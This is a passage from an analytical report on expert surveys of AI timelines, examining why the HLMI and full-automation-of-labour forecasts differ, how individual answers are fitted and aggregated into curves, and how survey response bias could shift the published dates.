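The second definition refers to an occupation as "the task". If an occupation is a task, then "every task" includes every occupation, and HLMI guarantees FAOL. FAOL could even come first, because it requires only that machines could be built, whereas HLMI requires machines that can already do the work. A consistent person's two curves should therefore satisfy

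F_FAOL(t) ≥ F_HLMI(t) for every year t.

If this holds for each person, it also holds for the average of everyone's curves, so averaging can't create the gap. Some respondents must have read the definitions differently or have views that depend on which definition they see.

The difficulty of combining tasks into a job might justify a short delay between the two dates, but hardly seven decades. A nurse takes blood, calms a frightened patient, notices that a dose looks wrong and decides which of these to do first. Machines might do each task better than she does but the whole job worse, or lose their cost advantage when passing work from one machine to another. However, nurses are also paid to set priorities and hand over work, so a strict reading of "every task" includes those too. Researchers in the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues also expected little or no extra delay when one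 broad system had to replace many specialised ones.

Jobs in which people want a human being may explain some of the gap. Both definitions tell respondents to ignore aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, which should keep these jobs from separating the two dates. But the instruction is harder to apply to a whole job, such as priest or professional footballer, when little may remain without those aspects. Some respondents might leave such jobs out, while others might conclude that machines will never do them. Respondents are more likely to think of these jobs when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

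*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but makes it look less strange than it is, because it defines HLMI in a way that the researchers whose forecasts produced the gap never saw. Its definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey and requires machines only to do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. Going from most professions to all of them could easily take decades.

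### What the FAOL group answered

Adamczewski tabulated the 2023 answers about FAOL before any curve fitting:

| Form | Question about FAOL | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 |
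| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

A typical answer about HLMI would be among the earliest answers about FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities form, half of the HLMI group put the 50% date within 20 years, but only about 15% of the FAOL group did. In the fixed-years form, half of the HLMI group gave at least a 30% chance within 20 years, compared with about 15% of the FAOL group. The gap appears in both forms, so the fixed-years effect doesn't explain it.

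The two groups differ proportionally most about early arrival. The median wait for a 10% chance is eight times as long for FAOL as for HLMI (40 years versus 5), while the wait for a 90% chance is only twice as long (100 years versus 50). When asked for the probability of FAOL within ten years, at least half of respondents answered zero.

Adamczewski also used each respondent's fitted curve to calculate the probability of FAOL by particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the probabilities are very low and a few are high. For 2080 and 2100, they split into one large cluster near zero and another near certainty, a sharper split than the HLMI forecasts ever show. For 2500, most are close to certainty, but a substantial minority are still well below it.

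The average FAOL curve therefore resembles few of the respondents' own curves. In Adamczewski's calculation, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI. An average cannot pass 80% while more than a fifth of the individual curves remain at zero.

Adamczewski calls opinion on FAOL extremely polarised, but curve fitting may exaggerate the split. The survey didn't ask anyone about 2080 or 2100. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and a curve fitted to three zeros stays near zero long afterwards. Some of those respondents may have thought FAOL would never arrive, while others may have expected it in 2120 and had no way to say so.

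### Could respondents expect a disaster?

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations in their preprint but don't settle on one. The simplest is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a catastrophe could give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI without contradicting themselves.

The fixed-years answers show how likely that catastrophe would have to be. Let d be the probability that a major disruption occurs by year t. Even if every disruption prevented FAOL, the probability of FAOL would be at least (1 − d) times the probability of HLMI in an undisrupted world. Rearranging gives

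d ≥ 1 − P(FAOL by t) / P(HLMI by t, if science continues).

The mean answers for a date ten years away were 6.0% for FAOL and 18.3% for HLMI, so d would have to be at least 67%. For a date 20 years away, the means were 12.3% and 34.7%, so d would have to be at least 65%. Treating the averages as one person's beliefs is only an approximation, but the typical researcher would have to think a major disruption to science by 2033 was twice as likely as not, which is far from plausible. The condition may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

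### Did they picture physical work or lost jobs?

The other answers give little support for the idea that some respondents thought of tasks as work done on a computer and of occupations as including physical work. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home by 2040, seven years before the HLMI date.

The FAOL group's answers about which jobs would likely be among the last to be automated support the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues sorted these jobs into standard occupational categories. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, so many AI researchers apparently expected work much like their own to be among the last automated. The sciences followed with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sport and media with 39. Some of these jobs, such as surgery, need manual skill,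 but neither construction nor repair work made the top five.

Respondents may also have answered about adoption, although they were told to think about feasibility. Grace and colleagues consider this possible after testing the questions on volunteers. The mistake is easier to make with occupations, because "automating a job" suggests replacing a person. This confusion would explain why so many people gave FAOL no chance within ten years. A laboratory might develop the necessary machines by then, but no economy could replace its whole workforce that fast.

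If every respondent had confused when jobs could be automated with when they would be, the dates for individual jobs should have been late too. But most respondents gave retail sales at least a 50% chance of becoming automatable by 2043. Shops would need time to replace their staff even after suitable machines existed, so these answers allow little time for adoption. A minority may still have misread the question, which could explain some of the cluster of answers near zero.

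### Did the earlier questions change the answer?

Only the FAOL group first estimates when particular jobs will be automated, ending with one that each respondent expects to be among the last. The wording and the preceding questions always change together, so the survey can't separate their effects. Measuring the effect of the preceding questions would require a third group to date FAOL without them, or to date HLMI after them.

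Walsh's 2017 survey gives indirect evidence on whether considering individual occupations leads people to give later dates. His AI experts had just considered 70 occupations, and their 50% date was 11 years later than the one the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave for the same milestone. The difference may also come from different people answering in different years. Even if the list of occupations caused all of it, the effect would be much smaller than the 69-year gap between automating every task and automating every job.

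Choosing one of the last jobs to be automated probably affects answers more than reading a list does, because the date given for that job sets a lower limit on the FAOL date. A researcher who has just written that judges will become automatable in 2130 can't date FAOL to 2060 without contradicting herself. An HLMI respondent can give an early date without considering any difficult case. The preceding questions may therefore make the FAOL answers more careful, and if so, some of the error is in the HLMI date.

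### Is the HLMI date too early?

HLMI arrives only when the last task becomes feasible. If T₁, T₂, … are the dates of the individual tasks, then

T_HLMI = max(T₁, T₂, …),

and HLMI can't be more likely by any year than the hardest task is. Grace and colleagues' 2023 results give these 50% dates for the hardest intellectual tasks on the list:

| Milestone | Years from 2023 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
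| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| HLMI | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |

The last row appears to break the rule because it dates a single task three years after "every task". That task was one of seven added in 2023, so earlier rounds don't allow the same comparison. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round doesn't allow it either.

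This alone is weak evidence of confusion. HLMI compares machines with human workers, and human mathematicians have failed to solve these problems for decades, so a machine could be better and cheaper than any mathematician and still not have solved one. Only about 250 people answered about each task, so the three-year difference could also be sampling error.

The short gap between HLMI and the other hard tasks is more revealing. If HLMI requires every human task to be feasible, its date should be well after those of the hardest tasks on a list of 39, unless most hard tasks become feasible together. Suppose ten tasks each have a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. If they depend on unrelated advances, the chance that all ten are feasible by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, it is 50%.

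A researcher could reasonably believe in the single breakthrough, because one very general system might learn to do everything. But that belief should also lead to earlier dates for FAOL, and in the FAOL group it evidently didn't. A more ordinary explanation is that people overestimate the chance that many things will all happen, a bias Tversky and Kahneman described in the same 1974 article that covered anchoring. HLMI respondents may have thought of a typical task and overlooked the word "every".

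Forecasts for AI research show a similar problem. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities form gave a 50% chance that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 50 years, compared with 40 years for HLMI. This one job was expected to take ten years longer than every task, including the job's own tasks. According to AI Impacts, the date for AI researchers moved about 25 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, nearly twice as far as the HLMI date. Respondents skipped the AI researcher question more often than any other ordinary question in 2023, though AI Impacts reports that 90% of those who saw it answered.

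The survey's extrapolation from past progress gave 19 more years in 2023 for a typical area of AI. This seems to favour the HLMI date over the FAOL date, but both HLMI and FAOL depend on progress in the slowest area.

### Who is contradicting whom?

Different people gave the HLMI and FAOL dates, so the gap doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. The same is true of the HLMI and AI research dates, because only the FAOL group dated particular jobs. But respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so if the HLMI group had received the FAOL questions, its average forecast would have been close to 2116. Researchers' views as a group therefore change with the question.

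Some answers from the same person can be compared. Respondents in both groups also date four of the 39 tasks, so roughly 170 people should have dated both HLMI and any given task, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem. Each member of the FAOL group dates the automation of several jobs and then of all jobs, and anyone who gives an earlier date for all jobs than for one of them has contradicted themselves. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can count these cases.

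Respondents may often have contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. About 650 people judged how likely AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the probabilities are far from consistent, because some traits imply others. If every respondent's answers had been consistent with those implications, the medians would have been too.

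### No settled forecast, or two different questions?

Most researchers may have no settled forecast and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. "Every task" might make them think of the latest AI systems, and "all occupations" of the hardest job they can think of. The fixed-years effect supports this interpretation, because the date moves by 17 years while the milestone stays the same. The FAOL date also supports it, because it moved by decades in both directions between rounds.

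The other interpretation is that researchers do have forecasts but understood HLMI and FAOL as different events. The two clusters of FAOL answers fit this interpretation better. If the word "occupations" only made people more cautious, the whole range of answers should have moved later. Two clusters could arise if some people were predicting what machines will be able to do and others were predicting a society in which nobody has a job. They could also reflect disagreement about whether the last few jobs can ever be automated.

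Respondents may not have realised how much their answers differed. Of the 671 asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet the dates by which individual respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving differed by decades.

Both interpretations are probably true in part. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times the gap between the two forms of the HLMI question, which suggests that different understandings add to the instability. This is a problem for Adamczewski's proposal to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, which makes most sense if both groups were predicting the same event. Using only one of the dates is no safer, because the people who gave the 2116 date first had to think about the jobs that would be hardest to automate, and the people who gave the 2047 date did not.

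## How are thousands of answers turned into one date?

Grace and colleagues turned each respondent's three answers about HLMI into a curve, averaged the 1,714 curves, and found that the average reached 50% in 2047. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same survey's answers with a different procedure, in work that AI Impacts announced in December 2024, and got 2073 for HLMI and FAOL together. Most of the 26-year difference comes from adding the FAOL answers. The choice of statistical method matters more for the early and late parts of the curve.

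### From three points to a curve

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. If a question asked for a number of years and someone typed "2033", the team changed the answer to 10. They dropped answers that were incomplete, contained no usable number or gave probabilities that fell over time. These exclusions removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 sets of answers about timing, or less than 8%.

The analysts then needed a full curve for each person, giving a probability for every year. Without these curves, they could not average forecasts across the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups, which had not answered about the same years. They also needed the curves to compare surveys, since "within 10 years" meant 2032 in the 2022 survey and 2033 in the 2023 survey.

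For each respondent, they chose a curve from the gamma family. If t is the number of years from the survey, a gamma CDF is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how sharply it rises. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. According to Adamczewski, the fitting software looked for the k and θ that minimise the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three points (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃):

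(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

With n respondents, the aggregate forecast is the arithmetic mean of their fitted curves at each year,

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the published date is the year in which F̄(t) = 50%.

### Why the curve misses some answers

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so two of the respondent's points are enough to fix both. The curve will then pass through the remaining point only by luck.

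The researcher from the start of this report gave HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. A gamma curve through her 10% and 50% points reaches about 95% at 60 years, higher than her 90%. The least-squares curve spreads the error across all three points, giving roughly 12%, 48% and 92%. It moves her 50% date by less than a year, so the fit is good for most purposes.

Other fits are much worse. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve could not match all three points, the software tended to match two closely and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

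Squared error allows this because it counts only the distance between two percentages. Moving someone from 90% to 99.98% costs about as much as moving them from 50% to 60%, although the first change turns a serious doubt into near certainty. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead, which adds up the following quantity over the three points:

−[p ln F(t) + (1 − p) ln(1 − F(t))].

Log loss grows quickly as the fitted probability approaches 0% or 100% while the respondent's answer does not. Fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% raises the loss above its minimum by more than 25 times as much as fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. Log loss therefore prevents the worst misfits, but it can't make a two-parameter curve pass through three arbitrary points.

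Another limitation of the gamma family is that every curve in it eventually climbs to 100%, even for people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 50, then writes "never" for 90%, which counts as 100 million years. The least-squares curve passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about a century. By 100 million years it is at practically 100%, so it misses the "never" answer by ten percentage points, the smallest error it can achieve. This helps explain why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number used for "never" made no difference. In the 2022 round they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave, which would produce almost the same curve for this person if that year was remote enough.

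To avoid distorting people's answers, Adamczewski replaced the gamma family with what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass through all three points. He developed the method and offers it through a paid service, but he has published the fitted curves so others can check the results.

Minimizing squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined, but the aggregate curve hardly moved when he switched to log loss, to flexible distributions or to other standard families such as the Weibull. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The 50% date is probably also less affected because the worst errors were never at the 50% point.

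### Mean, median or odds?

Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by some year. The mean is 34%, and the median is 10%. Another method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. Here the odds are 1/49, 1/9 and 9. Their product is 1/49, the cube root of that is about 0.273, and 0.273/1.273 gives a probability of about 21%.

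The methods differ in which answers affect their results. The table below shows what happens when the most sceptical respondent becomes a hundred times more sceptical (middle column) and when the most confident respondent moves close to the others' view (last column).

| Method | 2%, 10%, 90% | 0.02%, 10%, 90% | 2%, 10%, 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 34% | 33% | 8% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
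| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 6% | 6% |

The mean barely changes when an answer drops from 2% to 0.02%, though the first is a small chance and the second is almost none. The median doesn't change at all. The geometric mean of odds changes a lot, which makes it attractive if people who give extreme probabilities have good reasons for them, but it gives them too much influence if they are overconfident. One commenter on the forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* assumes that people who answered 100% about automation were overconfident, since it would be strange to write 100% and mean something like 90%.

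This method doesn't work on the ESPAI answers. If one respondent gives 0%, the product of the odds is zero, so the combined probability is 0% whatever the others answered. A single 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If both occur, the calculation is undefined. Such answers are common. When the fixed-years group gave the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073, more than a quarter answered 100%. Adamczewski found that many of the fitted HLMI and FAOL curves were also indistinguishable from 0% or 100% in nearly every year.

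Adamczewski tried limiting the extremes, for example by raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every one above 90% to 90%. In the three-person example, this changes the 2% to 10% and raises the geometric mean of odds from 21% to 32%, close to the ordinary mean. Similarly, the mean curve for the survey data roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. He considers those limits too severe because the survey itself asks people for dates at 10% and 90% probability. But limits of 1% or 0.1% would give very different results, and there is no principled way to choose between them, so he doesn't use this method for his main result.

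Analysts can also fix a probability and combine the years. Averaging the years fails because a date can't be earlier than the survey but there is no limit on how late it can be, so very late answers dominate the mean. Among people who named years for HLMI, the mean answer was 41 years for a 10% chance, 1,310 years for a 50% chance and about 457,000 years for a 90% chance. A geometric mean would reduce the influence of very late answers, but Adamczewski found problems similar to those with the odds.

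The median gives the same curve whether analysts combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. The argument is short for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the curves have reached 30% by 2050, which is also exactly when the median of everyone's 30% dates is 2050 or earlier. With an even number of curves, the two results can differ slightly because the median averages the two middle values.

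The two remaining workable methods, the mean of probabilities and the median, produce differently shaped curves. For HLMI, FAOL and all four named jobs, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. A confident minority pulls the mean up in the early years, when most respondents give low probabilities, and a sceptical minority pulls it down in later years, when most give high ones. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain.

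The mean can be interpreted as the probability someone would hold if they picked a respondent at random and adopted that person's forecast. It also reflects minority views that the median can miss. If 40% of researchers gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2035 and the other 60% gave it a 1% chance, the mean would be about 37% and the median 1%. A government planning for 2035 would want to know about the 40%, so relying on the median alone would be dangerous. However, careless or confused answers near 0% or 100% affect the mean as much as carefully considered ones.

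### The combined curve

To build his preferred curve, Adamczewski merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, uses flexible distributions and takes the median at each year. The table compares it with the curves he got from the earlier method, which fits gamma distributions and averages them.

| Curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
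| HLMI and FAOL combined, new method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using the earlier method, he gets a 50% date of 2110 for FAOL, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from the software. The older analysis used notebooks whose parts had to be run by hand in an undocumented order, and he wrote his program from scratch.

The combined curve reaches 80% earlier than either of the older curves. Merging the answers can't be the only cause, because an average of the HLMI and FAOL curves lies between them and so can't reach 80% before 2110.

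A rough calculation separates the effect of merging the two curves from the effect of using the median. Interpolating between the published points puts the HLMI curve at about 31% in 2037 and the FAOL curve at 10%, so their average passes 20% at about that time. The average reaches 50% by about 2080 and is only 65% in 2110. Merging alone would therefore move the 50% date from 2047 to somewhere near the 2070s. Using the median leaves that date roughly the same, but delays the 20% date by about a decade and moves the 80% date from some time after 2110 to 2103.

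Adamczewski rated each of his changes by how much it matters and how confident he is that it is an improvement:

| Change | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the range of responses | High, on how readers understand the result | Very high |
| Merging HLMI and FAOL | High, on how readers understand the result | Moderate |
| Median instead of mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Flexible instead of gamma curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

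The choice between the mean and the median affects the dates more than any other statistical choice, and it is the one he is least confident about. He calls the mean a reasonable option and says he picked the median "merely because it has the convenient property" of giving one answer in both directions. The dates of 2048 and 2103 are therefore no more reliable than the 2031 and 2110 of the earlier HLMI curve. Using them to argue that researchers see little chance of human-level AI before mid-century would depend heavily on a choice he does not strongly defend.

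Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his program for later rounds, but AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results doesn't explain how the organisers combined the answers. A date from that round may not be comparable with 2047, because switching from the mean to the median, or from HLMI alone to the merged answers, could shift the date even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Should HLMI and FAOL be merged?

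Adamczewski argues that the HLMI and FAOL answers should be merged because they are responses to two framings of the same question. Grace and colleagues already average over one framing effect when they combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so he thinks it would be inconsistent not to average over this one too.

He also thinks that one number will always become the headline. If the organisers publish two, readers can choose whichever suits them, and writers mostly quote HLMI. A combined figure would at least keep the FAOL answers from being ignored.

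The comparison with fixed years and fixed probabilities is not exact, however, because those two forms describe the same milestone under the same conditions. Only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted, so the combined curve has no clear condition attached to it. Only half of the forecasts behind the 2073 date allow for wars and other disasters.

Merging also requires a decision about weights. There were 1,714 forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so pooling them would give HLMI 69% of the total. That split came from the organisers' decision about how many people should see each question. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers until the two groups counted equally. Equal weighting is a sensible default when nobody knows which question is better, but neither ratio reflects evidence about which group is right. Resampling also adds no new information, so the FAOL half of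 the curve still rests on 774 people.

The weights matter a great deal when the groups are this far apart. By the earlier method, the 50% date is 2047 if HLMI gets all the weight and 2110 if FAOL does. A modest change in the weights can also move the median a long way in years when the FAOL answers split into two clusters with few answers between them.

The combined curve is a fair summary of how researchers answered two similar questions, but a poor forecast of either milestone. It is best to publish it beside the separate HLMI and FAOL curves, so that readers who need a date can use the definition that fits their purpose and compare the two curves to see how much the wording matters.

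### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

Very different groups of researchers can have the same mean forecast. If everyone in a group gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the mean is 50%. The mean is also 50% if half the group is certain that HLMI will have arrived by then and the other half is certain that it will not. In the first case, everyone is unsure, and consulting more of them would not help. In the second, half the group is badly wrong, so it would be worth finding out what each side knows.

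An average curve mixes these situations together. If each respondent's forecast has its own mean date and its own variance (the average squared distance from that mean), then

variance of the average forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual mean dates.

Suppose one researcher's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2080, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average of the two forecasts has a variance of 500, of which 100 comes from the researchers' own uncertainty and 400 from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is therefore about 22 years. The interval from 2031 to 2110 on the HLMI curve also combines uncertainty and disagreement, and the curve alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

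Taking the median can hide disagreement. Suppose three researchers are almost certain that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, 2050 and 2120 respectively. The median curve is then the middle researcher's curve, which rises steeply around 2050 as if the group confidently agreed on that date. This makes it even more important to show the individual forecasts alongside a median curve.

The shaded band in the original graphs is a 95% bootstrap confidence interval. It shows how much the average might have changed if the survey had reached other researchers from the same population, not how much respondents disagreed. Analysts produce it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the respondents, recalculating the average curve each time and marking the range that contains 95% of the results. If the probabilities for some year had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the 95% confidence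 interval for the average of 1,714 of them would extend less than 2 points either way. Grace and colleagues drew a random selection of individual curves on the same graph to give a sense of the disagreement, but readers can't measure it from a few dozen lines.

Adamczewski instead shades the area containing the middle half of respondents' curves. For 2048, when his combined curve is at 20%, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%. For 2103, when the combined curve is at 80%, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He tried wider bands, but the one containing 95% of the curves covered almost the entire graph.

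Some of this spread comes from framing effects, because the combined data mix four versions of the question. A separate band for each version would remove those effects but would still be wide. Among people who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%.

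## Who answers, and do they represent the field?

In October 2023, the ESPAI survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. Its 2047 date for HLMI represents the views of AI researchers in general only if the people contacted were a fair cross-section of the field and the 85% who did not respond would have given similar answers.

### Who is on the list?

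For each survey, the organisers build their list from researchers who published at selected venues the year before. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. One paper is enough to qualify, so a student who helped with one experiment counts as much as the head of a laboratory.

This method leaves out engineers who train and run AI systems but don't write papers, and company researchers whose employers keep their work private. It also leaves out people who publish only at other venues, such as robotics or computer vision conferences, and anyone who had no paper at the chosen venues in the qualifying year. In 2023 the organisers could not find an address for 8% of the authors on their list, and 8% of the emails bounced or failed.

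Even if all 18,459 recipients had answered, the survey would still have included no engineers who had never published. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that this problem could grow, because companies increasingly dominate AI research and have reasons to keep it secret.

Nobody has measured whether company staff who don't publish expect human-level AI sooner than published authors do. The heads of AI companies seem to expect very rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts are much more conservative than these executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But chief executives may be a poor guide to what their engineers think.

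O'Donovan and colleagues reached a wider range of researchers because the preprint repository they used is popular with those in companies and the public sector. Even so, 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Their list also included people who apply AI to other subjects, who may know less about how the technology is advancing.

### How many people answer?

The table gives response rates for the surveys since 2016 that published the number of people invited. It includes a survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues (2022), which covered AI catastrophes among other topics. The number invited to the 2022 ESPAI is an estimate based on the published response rate.

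| Survey | Invited | Responded | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019, new sample | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019, panel | 352 | 84 | 24% |
| ESPAI 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 | 7.6% |

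AI Impacts announced 1,580 respondents for the 2024 ESPAI without giving a response rate. In its methods FAQ, it says that tens of thousands of people did not respond that year. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was at most about 7%, or half the 2023 rate.

The FAQ also gives O'Donovan and colleagues' response rate as 4%, rather than the 7.6% they report. Both figures are correct but are based on different counts. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and 4,260 both completed it and ticked the consent box (4.3%). The fairest comparison with the 2023 ESPAI uses completed surveys, which gives 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for the ESPAI.

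Part of this difference may come from outdated email addresses. Grace and colleagues excluded bounced emails when calculating their response rate, while O'Donovan and colleagues divided by everyone on their list, including people whose papers were up to four years old. O'Donovan and colleagues also offered no payment and sent only two reminders.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, written as guidance for industry, to show that a 15% response rate is normal. The median rate across 199 online surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The ESPAI therefore did well for its size, which is to the organisers' credit, but a survey with a typical response rate can still produce a biased result.

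### Skipped questions and abandoned questionnaires

Few people who started the 2023 survey skipped questions or quit partway. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Critics sometimes confuse people who skipped questions with people who ignored the survey altogether.

If 5% of respondents left the survey before a given question and 4% of the rest skipped it, about 9% of the answers would be missing. If the remaining answers averaged 50%, the overall average would be about 46% if all the missing answers were 0%, and about 54% if they were all 100%.

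Dropout could have skewed the 2022 survey more, because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished. By the same calculation, the average answer to a question on the last page could have been off by 13 or 14 points in either direction. The organisers' figures for 2023 therefore don't show whether dropout skewed the 2022 results.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages of questions, because the software required an answer to go further, and human extinction first came up on the third page. Some may have left because they disliked the subject. But they make up less than 3% of the people contacted, so they matter far less than the thousands who never opened the survey.

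### What did the organisers do about it?

The organisers tried to attract people who had no special interest in the future of AI. The $50 payment gave such people a reason to take part, and the trial group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid group. The organisers also discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders. Reminders seem to increase the response rate considerably. In 2022, 8% to 9% of recipients responded to early batches of invitations, and the rate rose to about 17% after several reminders.

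The invitation mentioned AI progress but not risk, which should have made the answers about risk more representative. It did less to prevent selection bias in the HLMI dates, because researchers who consider predictions about AI progress a waste of time could have declined after reading it, and they might well have given later dates than those who took part.

Few respondents had a strong prior interest in the subject. 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Removing the 7.6% would leave the average probability of HLMI by 2047 between 46% and 54%, so that group can't have produced the result alone. People with a milder interest may still have answered more often than people with none.

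### Which groups answered less often?

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. They compared gender, region, citations, the year each person began a PhD, and whether the person worked in industry or academia. Four groups were underrepresented:

- **Industry staff** were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
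- **Women** were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- **People with at least 1,000 citations** were 69% as likely to respond as people on the list in general.
- **People in Asia** were 84% as likely to respond as people on the list in general.

The first two figures compare respondents with non-respondents, and the last two compare a group's response rate with the overall rate. The FAQ mixes up these comparisons when it gives women's participation as 66% of the base rate. The journal article's figure converts to a response rate of about 10% for women, or 70% of the overall rate, so the error makes little difference. The figure for industry staff also converts to a response rate of about 10%.

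The two publications also describe the Asian group differently. The article refers to people in Asia, while the FAQ refers to people who did their undergraduate study there. The second group is the one known to give earlier dates for HLMI, by about 11 years. Assuming that the 84% applies to them, it is possible to estimate how much their absence changed the result. They made up 39% of the respondents who forecast HLMI and whose region is known. With full participation, their share would have been about 39% ÷ 0.84 = 46%. The average date would then move by roughly

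(46% − 39%) × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years,

from 2047 to 2046.

The shortage of women among respondents can't have had much effect on the date either. Only about one in ten people on the list is a woman, so full participation would raise women's share of the sample by three or four percentage points. Even if women's forecasts differed from men's by 20 years, the average would move by less than a year.

Industry staff are a larger group, so their underrepresentation could matter more. If they made up 20% of respondents, they would be about 31% of everyone on the list. A ten-year difference between their forecasts and everyone else's would then shift the average forecast by about a year.

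These corrections are small, but they deal only with traits the organisers could look up. They work only if, within each group, the people who answered think like those who didn't. A woman at a company who finds AI forecasts absurd may ignore the survey, while a colleague who enjoys them fills it in. Correcting for gender and employer doesn't account for that difference.

### How far off could the date be?

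Without any assumptions about the people who did not respond, the survey says almost nothing about the whole list. Let r be the response rate, R the average answer among respondents and N the average that non-respondents would have given. The average for everyone on the list is

r × R + (1 − r) × N.

If 15% of the people on the list respond and half of those respondents expect HLMI before 2047, that half makes up 0.15 × 50% = 7.5% of the list. The share of the whole list that expects HLMI before 2047 could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondent agrees, to 7.5% + 85% = 92.5%, if every non-respondent does.

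The same limits apply to the published forecast, which is an average of probabilities. Respondents on average gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so the average for everyone on the list could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. That wider average could reach 50% in almost any year after the survey, or never.

The gap between the two limits is 1 minus the response rate, so raising the rate narrows it only slowly. The 21% response rate in 2016 gives limits of 10.5% and 89.5%. Even a 60% response rate would give limits of 30% and 70%.

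The error itself depends on both the response rate and the difference between the two groups:

error = (1 − r) × (R − N).

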